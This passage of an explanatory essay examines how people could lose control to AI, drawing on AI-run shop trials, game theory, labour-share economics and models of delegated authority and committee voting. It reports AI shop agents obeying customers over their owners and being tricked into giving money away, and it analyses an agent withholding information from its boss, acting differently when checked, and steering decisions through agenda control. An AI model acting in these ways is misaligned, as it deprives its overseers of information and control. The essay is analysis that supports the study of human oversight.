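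Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes an account of its AI manager ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The company has since let AI systems choose the business as well, which is close to letting them write their own directive. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen of these ventures, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All fifteen had lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and together they had made twelve sales.

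These are small trials, and few new businesses make money in their first months under any manager. Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius, which a normal shop's customers mostly don't do. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models, so poor results in 2026 don't mean that AI will remain unable to carry out directives for long. The trials do show that obedience is less simple than it sounds. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training its models to be helpful. Claudius was too ready to do what people told it, and it followed customers' instructions as readily as those of the people who had given it the shop.

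The trials provide little evidence about an abrupt loss of control. Claudius and Luna gave away money and time off instead of gathering resources, and the experimenters could step in when something went wrong, but the forecast concerns far more capable systems. They do support the claim that developers haven't solved alignment even for a small shop, though they don't show that solving it would be enough to keep people in control.

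### Two firms with faithful advisers

Suppose the chair firm has one serious competitor, and each firm has an AI adviser that serves its owner perfectly. Each owner has to decide whether people should keep reviewing the agents' decisions. Review is slow. If both firms keep it, each earns 10. If both drop it, each earns 8, perhaps because they make more mistakes and spend what they save on undercutting each other. If only one drops it, that firm takes customers from the other and earns 13, while the firm that kept review earns 6.

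| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Chair firm keeps review** | Chair firm 10, rival 10 | Chair firm 6, rival 13 |
| **Chair firm drops review** | Chair firm 13, rival 6 | Chair firm 8, rival 8 |

If the rival keeps review, the chair firm raises its earnings from 10 to 13 by dropping it. If the rival drops review, the chair firm raises its earnings from 6 to 8 by dropping it too. An adviser that aims to maximize its owner's profit therefore recommends dropping review, whatever it expects the rival to do. The rival's adviser recommends the same for the same reason. Both firms end up earning 8 when they could have earned 10 by keeping review, and nobody checks the agents, even though neither adviser lied, misunderstood its instructions or pursued a goal of its own.

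Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest reason to doubt that alignment settles the question. But the numbers include only profit. If the owner would give up more than 3 to keep people in charge, an adviser that knew this would recommend keeping review in both columns. She may well be willing to, but she told the agent only to make the firm profitable. The dilemma therefore comes partly from her directive, and a good adviser would ask what she would give up to keep people in charge before recommending anything.

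In the example, the owner of the careful firm can afford to keep review. She is less rich, but her firm still earns 6 and survives. Her rival could, however, use its extra earnings to cut prices further until that 6 became a loss. Davidson complains that people who warn of gradual disempowerment seldom say how strong such pressure would be. His complaint is fair, because the conclusion depends on the size of the numbers, and nobody has measured them for real firms.

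Davidson also answers that the advisers, besides recommending a move, could tell both owners that they are heading for 8 each and draft a contract in which both firms keep review. The contract would need a penalty of more than 3 for dropping review. A firm that cheated while its rival kept its word would then earn less than the 10 it would get by keeping review. A firm whose rival had already cheated would earn 6 by keeping review, which is more than the 8 minus the penalty it would earn by dropping it. AI could make such contracts much cheaper to negotiate and monitor.

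The firms might keep review without a penalty if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each threatens to drop review for good if the other does. A firm that cheated would gain 3 in the first year and lose 2 in every year after that. Cheating wouldn't pay for a firm that values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's. If the rival took two years to notice, the figure would rise to about 77%, so an owner who wants quick results would be more tempted to cheat.

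Either arrangement depends on each firm being able to tell what the other is doing. An auditor can confirm that the rival employs reviewers, but it is much harder to confirm that they read what they approve. Any new firm that opens without human review would have to join, or the two that signed would both lose customers to it. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between the only two chair makers to keep a costly practice could look to a regulator like a cartel. A law that required every firm to use human review would solve most of these problems, but the owners would then rely on the state and its inspectors.

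The firms in the example are also identical, which makes a fair contract easy to write. A firm with much better AI might expect to earn more than 10 even after both dropped review. A faithful adviser would then tell its owner not to sign, or to sign only for a large payment. Kulveit's worry about unequal representatives also applies here. In Anthropic's marketplace, the people with weaker agents got worse terms without knowing it.

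Governments have the same problem with fewer means of solving it. If two states are each considering whether to take officers out of military decisions, no court above them can enforce a penalty, and each has good reason to hide what its systems do. They could still admit each other's inspectors and threaten to respond in kind. Advisers on both sides could help work out the terms, but each government would first have to show the inspectors systems it normally keeps secret.

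## Whether the economy still needs people

A contract between two owners, or a treaty between two governments, protects only the people those parties choose to protect. Everyone else needs some influence of their own, and most adults get a good part of it from their work. An employer who depends on people has to bargain with them, because output falls if workers leave or strike. Kulveit and colleagues point out that unions lose this leverage once employers can use AI instead. People who refuse to work for a harmful industry lose it too, since the industry could use AI in their place.

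Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to leave people with work that firms can't do without. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to take over nearly everything, as do Drago and Laine. Economists have modelled both outcomes, and their results differ mostly because they assume different things about the last few tasks that AI can't do.

### Wages and the labour share

The labour share of national income is a better guide to workers' influence than wages are, because it roughly reflects how much of the economy depends on workers. Wages measure what workers can buy, and they can rise while the labour share falls. If wages double while total income grows tenfold, workers live better than before but their share falls to a fifth of what it was.

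Workers' share of income is only a rough guide to their leverage. Millions of workers who can't organise may have little leverage even if they earn most of the income, while a few thousand air traffic controllers can ground a country's flights.

A made-up economy with two inputs shows what can happen to both measures. People supply an amount of work H, AI supplies an amount A, and the two count equally towards output Y:

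Y = (½H^ρ + ½A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can use more of one input in place of the other. If it is below 1, each input is of little use without the other, as with a lorry and its driver. If it is above 1, firms can largely make do with whichever is cheaper. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more unit of human work would add to output, so:

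wage = ½(Y/H)^(1/σ), and labour share = wage × H/Y

At the start, H and A are both 1, so output is 1, the wage is 0.5 and the labour share is 50%, whatever the elasticity. The amount of AI work then rises to 10 while people do as much as before.

| After AI work rises to 10 | Output | Wage | Labour share | Loss if everyone stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5) | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% | 100% |
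| AI is a good substitute (σ = 2) | 4.33 | 1.04 | 24% | 42% |
| σ = 0.5, but AI can also do the human part for 0.2 a unit | 13.7 | 0.2 | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |

The numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. In the top row, AI work is so plentiful that human work becomes the scarce input, and people collect most of the gains. In the middle row, workers earn twice as much as before, but a general strike that would once have cut output by 75% would now cut it by 42%. They are better off but have less influence, which is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

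The bottom row starts from the same economy as the top one, but a machine can do the human part for 0.2, so no employer will pay a person 1.65 for it. Firms buy the machine version until another unit adds only 0.2 to output, and people have to accept the same price for their work. This can happen without AI being better than people at the human part, as long as it is good enough and cheap.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

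Real work consists of many tasks, and AI won't learn them all at once. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine would need. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. At any moment, machines can do all the tasks below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as in the top row of the table.

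Automating another task tends to raise wages by increasing output, because plentiful machines take over work that scarce people were doing. But it also lowers wages, because the displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Building more machines raises wages by making the remaining human work relatively scarcer. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment in machines.

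A unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital until the automated fraction of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, and L is the amount of labour. Beyond that point, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to do work that machines can also do. A unit of labour then earns no more than a unit of capital.

Wages can fall abruptly. In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Wages are still climbing steeply when machines can do 80% of tasks. They start to fall soon afterwards, and have dropped by about 85% by the time machines can do about 91% of tasks. A country in this position could have record wages shortly before they collapse.

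Whether wages collapse, and whether the collapse lasts, depends mainly on how complex human tasks can get. Korinek and Suh reason that the brain's capacity is finite, so there may be a most complex task that people can do. If there is, machines will eventually be able to do it, and wages will collapse no matter how much people save and invest. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever.

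In their simulations, wages depend on how quickly machines take over tasks. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, AI quickly takes over a large part of human work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse in this case, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model, states more generally that wages may fall because automation comes too quickly, even if some tasks always remain for people.

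With the values used in these simulations, the paper's formulas imply that faster automation raises long-run wage growth up to the rate at which machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, wage growth slows, and above 18% a year, wages stop growing.

Two extensions of the model make the outlook worse for most workers. One adds a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. If a tenth of income goes to its owners, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow, and labour stops being scarce after about 25 years. The other allows workers to differ in skill. A shrinking group of superstars earns more and more, while automation devalues everyone else's work. The economy would still need the superstars, but most people would have no valuable labour to withhold.

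Society can also keep human labor scarce by reserving some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give the examples of priests and judges, whose work people might want to leave to humans even if machines could do it. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation became technically possible. But they give people less influence than jobs that machines can't do, because they last only as long as customers or lawmakers insist on a human. People would need another source of influence to protect these jobs.

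### When every worker has a machine price

Korinek and Suh treat full automation as one possibility among several, while *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from it. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that computers will become able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. He includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. He also includes therapy and nursing, arguing that enough computation could make up for any missing human touch.

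He then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as live entertainment, is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. As computing power becomes abundant, firms automate all bottleneck work. They may leave some supplementary work to people because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

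People can still find work in this economy (the bottom row of the table), but their wages are no higher than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Total income grows with the supply of computing power, but the value of human work doesn't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo notes that "we would not be missed" if we stopped working in his future economy, whereas today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped.

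He lists decision making, policing and national security as probable bottlenecks, and arts, hospitality and the work of judges as possibly supplementary. He stresses that the lists are only illustrative, but if they are roughly right, people could stay employed in work that isn't essential to the economy while machines make most of the essential decisions.

Restrepo is more optimistic about wages than about the labour share. He argues that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If they would earn more there, the wider economy must be paying them less than they are worth, which competition rules out. The fall to 0.2 in the worked example is consistent with this, because people there can do only half of the work and produce nothing on their own.

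The argument is about workers as a group, so individual workers could still lose a great deal. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI businesses for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both. Even if he is right, the zone would need a government willing to leave it alone. At best, the option of leaving gives people a minimum income but no say over the economy they have left.

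How quickly the labour share would fall depends on quantities that nobody knows well. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and that a single brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, eight billion brains do at least 80,000 times as much computation as all the computers. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, and the total has grown since. Machines may also need far less computation than a brain does for the same job, as a pocket calculator does for long division. Still, the comparison suggests that years could pass between the invention of AGI and the point at which human work stopped mattering.

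The path of wages also depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually and total wages to rise throughout. If firms have plenty of computing power and are waiting for better software, each advance takes effect at once. Workers' pay then drops suddenly when the last of their tasks that AI couldn't do is automated, while other workers temporarily earn a premium.

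### The weakest link

In another group of models, a few remaining human tasks can greatly limit total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat tasks as links in a chain, so total output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. They set the elasticity at 0.3, which makes tasks even harder to substitute for one another than in the top row of the table.

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. Even if AI could do everything that software now does, in unlimited amounts and at no cost, output would rise by only about 2% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. In general, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is the share of the economy that AI makes unlimited and σ is the elasticity. If AI did all the cognitive work that a remote worker could do, roughly a third of the economy, output would rise by only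 18% with an elasticity of 0.3.

That 18% gain depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, but some of the displaced office workers would move into the remaining tasks and raise output further. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this belief in weak links.

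Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, including the automation of research. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100% and workers' share falls to zero. If 3% of tasks always need people, nearly all income eventually goes to workers instead. In an intermediate case, where the fraction of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share settles at about 36%, close to where it is now.

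So the last 3% of tasks determines whether people end up with almost all of the income or none of it. When the simulation continues the pattern of past automation, economic growth is nearly the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. By 2060, incomes are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, draws the hopeful conclusion that humanity may have time to deal with inequality and political problems first.

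The delay is much shorter if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the model, growth then passes 6% a year by 2030, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks still need people. An infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy, but the result shows how much the 75-year delay depends on the future resembling the past.

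The evidence about that history is shaky. To find out how much work firms had automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had taken them over, a step they call "heroic". In their baseline estimate, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's automation rate is double the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The February talk that Balsinde summarises gave a figure of 5 points, so the estimate was still changing when the March draft appeared.

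In this model, economic growth can be slow even if AI improves quickly. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports that Charles Jones, one of the pair, expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly. He thinks people will remain essential because they direct the machines. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones observes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

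Jones and Restrepo disagree most here, since Restrepo expects machines to take over decision making because the economy needs so much of it. If Jones is right, directing AI is the weak link, and people who can do it will be well paid and hard to ignore. His observation is accurate for today's computers, but it is a risky basis for a forecast because the best model in Anthropic's tests already beat people more often than not at choosing the next step in research.

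Jones also warns that weak links make an economy fragile, because an attacker who breaks one, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage. Strikers rely on the same fragility when they withhold one essential task. If an AI replacement is ready for every link, the economy is better protected against both attacks and strikes.

### What the figures can show so far

The US labour share has already fallen, though mostly for reasons that predate today's AI. Jones and Tonetti's figures for capital's share imply that workers' share of income in American private business fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT was barely a year old. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) dates the decline to the 1980s and reports that workers are getting little of the present investment boom. Kulveit and colleagues describe the share as stable, but they use a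 broader measure. The nine-point fall is far smaller than any model of full replacement predicts.

Individual employers give conflicting signals. Benjamin Jones (2026) begins *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* with Block, which announced cuts from 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000, saying AI tools meant it needed fewer people. He argues that bottlenecks and changing prices could still make automation good for workers, for much the same reason as in the top row of the table. Block's explanation deserves some caution, since blaming AI sounds better than admitting to overhiring. The Mayo Clinic, by contrast, has a growing staff of radiologists, as one would expect if the radiologist is the weak link.

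National employment data may not show soon whether the economy still needs people. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cautions that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in employment, output or productivity. If young people found fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work, that would fit Drago and Laine's prediction that firms stop hiring at the bottom first. But it could equally reflect high interest rates or a correction after a hiring boom, because firms also tend to cut junior hiring first in a downturn. To attribute the change to AI confidently, researchers would have to compare jobs that are and aren't exposed to AI within the same firms, and show that the gap between them opened after those firms adopted AI.

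Surveys of how many firms use AI provide even less information about whether it is replacing people. A company that drafts emails with a chatbot may give the same answer as one that has replaced its accounts department with AI. A more useful survey would ask firms which tasks they could no longer staff with people and which they still couldn't give to AI.

Software is probably the best place to see whether other work limits output when AI speeds up one task, because AI has gone furthest there and writing code is only one step in producing and selling software. If programmers produced several times as much code with AI while firms released only slightly more software, then testing, deciding what to build or finding customers would be holding output back. If releases rose as much as the code did, AI would have improved those steps too. OpenAI's research organisation is consistent with either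 possibility, since its agents now run for more hours than its staff work, but people still step in on many of the longer tasks.

People can accept all of this evidence and still expect very different things. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment describes the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large part of office work within about a decade; the "patient", who expect displacement to take several decades or longer; and the "excited", who think AI will create more opportunities for people than it removes. Some future measurements would distinguish between the economic models better than current ones do.

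| Possible reading | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Wages rise quickly in work that AI can't do, while automated work gets cheaper | Weak links, but also the years before a collapse in Korinek and Suh |
| Wages fall across many occupations, then recover as investment catches up | Korinek and Suh's burst of automation with hard tasks left over |
| Pay in one occupation after another settles at the cost of the AI that could do the job | Restrepo |
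| The labour share holds steady while automation speeds up | The intermediate case in Jones and Tonetti |

The top row of this table is the biggest problem for anyone hoping for an early warning, because wages would be good both in an economy that will always need people and in one that is about to stop needing them. Data on the tasks AI has already taken over also can't show whether it will take over the last few.

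Strikes would test workers' influence more directly than wages do. Researchers could measure how far output falls when workers at a highly automated firm walk out, and how soon managers restore it with AI. If the chair firm's staff stayed home for a month and every order still went out on time, the owner would know she no longer needed them, even if she was paying them more than ever.

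## How a person can keep the right to decide and lose the decision

An owner who no longer needs her staff still has the right to decide what the firm does, and citizens whose work nobody needs may still have the vote. How much control that right gives them depends partly on what they know. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a mathematical model of how a boss can keep all the formal authority while a subordinate makes most of the decisions. Aghion and Tirole had human hierarchies in mind, such as a board that approves whatever its executives propose. But the model only needs one party with the right to decide and another that may be better informed, so it also fits an owner and an AI agent.

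### When approving is the sensible choice

Suppose the chair firm has to choose a new product from many candidates. The owner studies them and has probability E of learning what each would bring. The agent studies them too and has probability e of learning the same. If the owner learns this, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent does, it recommends the product that is best by its own standard, and she accepts. If neither does, the firm launches nothing, because some candidates would ruin the firm and picking one at random would be foolish.

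The agent therefore really decides with probability (1 − E)e, although the owner could overrule it every time.

Let the owner's benefit from her own favourite be 1, and her average benefit from the agent's favourite be α. The closer the agent's aims are to hers, the closer α is to 1. If only two candidates are serious, one worth 1 to her and the other worth nothing, α is simply the chance that she and the agent favour the same one. Leaving aside the cost of her time, she can expect:

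E + (1 − E)eα

Now suppose the agent gets much better at studying products and the owner largely stops.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is informed (E) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Agent is informed (e) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Owner decides | 60% | 5% |
| Agent decides | 20% | 90% |
| Firm launches nothing | 20% | 5% |
| Owner can expect | 0.6 + 0.2α | 0.05 + 0.9α |

The owner gains from the change only if α is above about 0.78. With an α of 0.9, her expected benefit rises from 0.78 to 0.86, but with an α of 0.5, it falls from 0.70 to 0.50. If she also saves hours worth 0.2 to her, she gains whenever α is above about 0.5. In all these cases the agent makes 90% of the decisions, so she can be better off even though she has lost most of her control.

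She is worse off because she studies products less. If she had kept studying them as before, the rise in e to 0.95 would have made her better off at any α above zero. But a better agent gives her less reason to study. She gets 1 when she is informed and eα on average when she isn't, so being informed is worth 1 − eα. With an α of 0.9, that value falls from 0.55 to about 0.15 as the agent improves, so she would study less even if her time were no more valuable than before.

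CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* reports that some researchers fear people will become thoughtless "approvers". However, the owner in the model has a good reason to approve, because she knows so little that she would do worse by refusing. Telling her to take her responsibilities more seriously wouldn't help unless she also had the time and knowledge to judge the proposal.

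Aghion and Tirole note an exception that matters for AI. Their result assumes that the agent's favourite product is never worse for the owner than doing nothing. If some products would harm her, and the agent can prove which ones, she can block them even if she is uninformed, by refusing to approve any proposal until the agent proves it isn't one of them. This works only if she can verify the proof. She can check a safety certificate or a signed contract with a supplier, but not a forecast of demand in three years' time.

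### Why attention runs short

E can also fall because there is too much to check. Aghion and Tirole mention a common complaint that the headquarters of 1960s conglomerates were responsible for more businesses than they could understand. AI makes this kind of overload easy to create because firms can copy agents cheaply.

Suppose each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform asked a person for one approval an hour, and each approval took two minutes. The requests would keep 1,000 reviewers busy. If the agents ran day and night, the company would need 4,200 people on forty-hour weeks. With only 50 reviewers on duty, each request would get six seconds. These rates are invented, and a company could group similar requests or show people only the important ones, but somebody or something would then have to decide which requests are important.

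Time pressure has a similar effect. In one version of the model, the owner can start checking only after the agent has made its proposal, and she loses sales while she checks. The sooner the product will be obsolete, the less time she spends checking it. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves at once. So if rivals use AI to bring out products faster, she has reason to check each proposal less, even if she doesn't receive more of them.

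People who share the right to decide may also leave the checking to one another. If ten partners each receive a tenth of the profit, each has much less reason to study a proposal than a sole owner would. Aghion and Tirole show that the opposite can also happen, because ten people who each put a little effort into checking may catch more than one person who is already stretched. Shareholders and voters share their rights among far more people, and few of them would gain much by checking on their own.

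A boss has better reason to leave work unsupervised when its results are easy to measure. The business historian Alfred Chandler, whom Aghion and Tirole cite, observed that General Electric's head office in the 1980s ran its mature businesses mainly through budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where success was harder to measure. By the same logic, the chair firm's owner could safely ignore most invoices and should spend her time on the product range. When she gives the directive "Make this firm profitable", she is tempted to treat the whole firm as if profit alone measured its success.

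Overloading the boss has one benefit in Aghion and Tirole's model that probably doesn't carry over to AI. A human manager who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so a busy boss gets more initiative from her staff. They conclude that the best-run firms always keep their bosses somewhat overloaded. An AI agent has no obvious reason to work less hard because a person may reject the result. The owner can therefore check an AI agent as much as she is able to without reducing its initiative, as she might with a person's.

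The model also shows when an agent gains by keeping its boss ignorant. Suppose the agent knows something that would make the products easier for her to study. If she becomes informed, she chooses her own favourite, which gives the agent a fraction β of the benefit it would get from its own. If she doesn't, the agent gets its own favourite with probability e. It therefore gains from sharing what it knows only if β is greater than e. When e is 0.5, an agent with moderately similar aims would share, but when e is 0.95, only one with almost identical aims would. This may not apply to a well-aligned AI system, which may have no separate benefit to protect. But a system with aims of its own gains more from withholding information as it becomes more capable.

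### Taking a decision back

The owner can let the agent go ahead and stop it later instead of checking everything in advance. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation and compare it to a president who decides many things alone but can lose that power through impeachment.

Suppose returning to the product she prefers would be worth either 20 or 100 to her, and switching would cost 50. She would correct the serious mistakes and live with the minor ones. A few years later, the firm has no one left who can make the old product, and switching costs 120. She now corrects nothing, although her contract with the agent's supplier still gives her the right to overrule the agent whenever she likes.

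### When a committee decides

Boards, courts and parliaments make many important decisions as groups. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to study whether people keep control of such bodies. Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND. Their model centres on decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

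Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can change the results. People may drop out of the decision (disenfranchisement), AI systems may join the deciding group (AI enfranchisement), or AI may gain power over which options reach the people who choose (agenda control).

A committee of five that decides by majority illustrates the first two. Any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans.

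| Committee | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones | Fewest people needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Two people leave and nobody replaces them | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI takes two of the five seats, and they vote independently | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| AI takes two of the five seats, and they always vote together | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| AI takes three of the five seats, and they always vote together | 1 | 0 | 0 |

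Once AI has two seats, the three remaining people can win without it only if they all agree. If the two AI members always vote together, the number of minimal coalitions falls to four. One is the three people together, and each of the other three is both AI members plus one person.

Voting together gives the two AI members a larger share of the influence than of the seats. Suppose each person is equally likely to vote either way, and so is the AI pair. In the all-human committee, each member could change the result by switching sides in 37.5% of votes. With the AI pair present, each person could change it in 25% of votes, and the pair could change it in 75%.

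AI members of a committee might well vote the same way without anyone arranging it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and models will dominate the market for AI agents, at least at first. Decisions that millions of people used to make separately could then, in effect, come from a few sources. Copies of one model would probably agree most of the time, whether they sat on the same committee or on thousands of different ones.

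The committee's bottom row is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call the end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. When AI had two seats, no motion could pass without at least one person's vote. With three, the AI members can pass any motion on their own, so people have lost the power to decide anything. A count of seats would miss this loss because it would show only a steady rise from two to three.

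The number of minimal coalitions can mislead on its own. A human dictator would also be a single minimal coalition. So would a jury that must be unanimous, since its only decisive coalition is all twelve jurors, yet few people would say that jurors have lost their influence. The other two measures, the coalition's size and membership, distinguish these cases.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, gives several reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The first reason is weak for a single committee, because a parliament or a group of shareholders can usually dissolve it. The loss becomes much harder to reverse if the bodies above the committee have lost control in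 the same way.

### Choosing what people vote on

AI can shape a committee's decision without being a member. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options that AI has left out. If an AI system cuts forty possible factory sites to three, a committee of five can debate those three for a week without learning that they would all have preferred one of the sites it cut. The chair firm's owner was in this position when she chose among three directions her agent had drafted.

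Counting votes alone would miss the AI system's influence, since all five voters are human. One way to include it is to count the system as part of every coalition that needs its cooperation. A site can win only if the system lists it and three people vote for it, so the system belongs to all ten minimal coalitions. When it held two seats that voted independently, it belonged to nine. The system can block a site by not listing it, but it still can't get one approved without three people's votes.

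Control over the order of votes can go further. Suppose three managers at the chair firm have to choose one line of business.

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Office chairs | School chairs | Repairs |
| Production | School chairs | Repairs | Office chairs |
| Finance | Repairs | Office chairs | School chairs |

Three managers would vote two to one for office chairs over school chairs, for school chairs over repairs, and for repairs over office chairs. An AI system prepares their meeting by choosing which two options they vote on first, and the winner then faces the third. If they start with school chairs against repairs, office chairs win the final vote. If they start with office chairs against school chairs, repairs win. If they start with repairs against office chairs, school chairs win. The system can therefore bring about any of the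 three results, even though the managers see every option and vote honestly. It could not do this if two managers had the same first choice.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that groups can't fully escape this kind of problem. If a finite group's rule always ranks three or more options consistently, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how the members rank those two, then it gives one member the power to decide every ranking. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* describes how Kirman and Sondermann later derived this dictatorship from the structure of the decisive coalitions. RAND's end state is similar, though its coalition can have several members. Majority voting avoids a dictator but allows circular preferences like the managers', so the person or system that sets the agenda can affect the result.

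### How often people say no

Boudreaux suggests to RAND that warning signs could include how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a system's authority is. Aghion and Tirole also considered counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, but warned that the count needs correcting because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal.

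Their model also shows that a low rejection rate can mean either that the owner has lost control or that she has an excellent agent. She overrules the agent only when she is informed and disagrees. With two serious candidates, she therefore rejects a share E(1 − α) of its proposals, where E is how often she is informed and α is how often she would agree with the agent if informed. If α is 0.8 and E drops from 0.6 to 0.05, she loses control and her rejection rate falls from 12% to 1%. But an owner who was still informed 60% of the time would also reject only about 1% of proposals if her agent were excellent, with an α of 0.98.

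A boss may also know enough to object but choose to let minor matters pass. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for intervening only when something important is at stake, so that their staff keep taking the initiative. Researchers can therefore learn little from a low rejection rate unless they also find out how often the approver knew enough to disagree, which they can test in experiments.

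### What the models leave out

Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, but a real owner can learn about her agent from its results. Suppose it makes 200 decisions and she studies ten of them, chosen at random. If α is 0.5, the chance that its choice matches hers all ten times is about one in a thousand, so she can discover that she has a bad agent by checking only 5% of its decisions. Ten checks are much less useful for identifying a mediocre agent. One with an α of 0.75, just too low for her to have gained in the first example, has about a 6% chance of matching all ten of her choices, while a good one with an α of 0.9 has only a 35% chance. An owner who approves decisions without checking them may therefore have good reason to trust her agent, particularly for work such as collecting invoices, where results come quickly. That trust is harder to justify for a five-year plan, or for an agent that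 behaves differently when it detects a check.

The basic models also leave out the right to dismiss the agent. Voters read very few bills, but a government that expects an election has reason to care what they think. Dismissal may not matter to an AI agent, but the company that sells it wants to keep its customers. In the five-seat committee, only one of the ten possible three-member majorities is still all human, but it has more power than that share suggests if its members can vote to remove the AI members. The threat of removal is weaker if every replacement runs on the same AI model.

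Competing advisers could restore some of the owner's control with modest effort on her part. Suppose she has two agents, and each proposes the better of two products 70% of the time, independently of the other. If she accepts whenever they agree and studies the question herself whenever they don't, she has to study 42% of decisions. She accepts the wrong product 9% of the time, compared with 30% if she followed one agent. Two copies of the same model would often make the same errors. If they always did, they would never disagree, and she would accept the wrong product 30% of the time.

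The hardest omission to repair is that both models take people's preferences as given, although an adviser who drafts the owner's options and explains their merits may change what the owner wants. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulates a related effect. A person chooses between actions while an AI system suggests the most valuable one and also slightly influences what the actions are worth. The simulated people lost options even though the system was meant to help them. They kept their options when the simulation set a hard limit on how far the system could reduce an action's value. The loss depends on assuming that the system has this influence, so the simulation supports the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

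If the chair firm's owner grew to like whatever her agent proposed, α would rise towards 1 without any change in the agent. She would override it less, feel more satisfied and, by the model's measure, be better off. Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If the owner kept a record of her own ideas in this way, she could see that her preferences had changed, but she couldn't tell from it whether the agent had given her good reasons to change them.

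## What studies show about people who approve, follow and rely on AI

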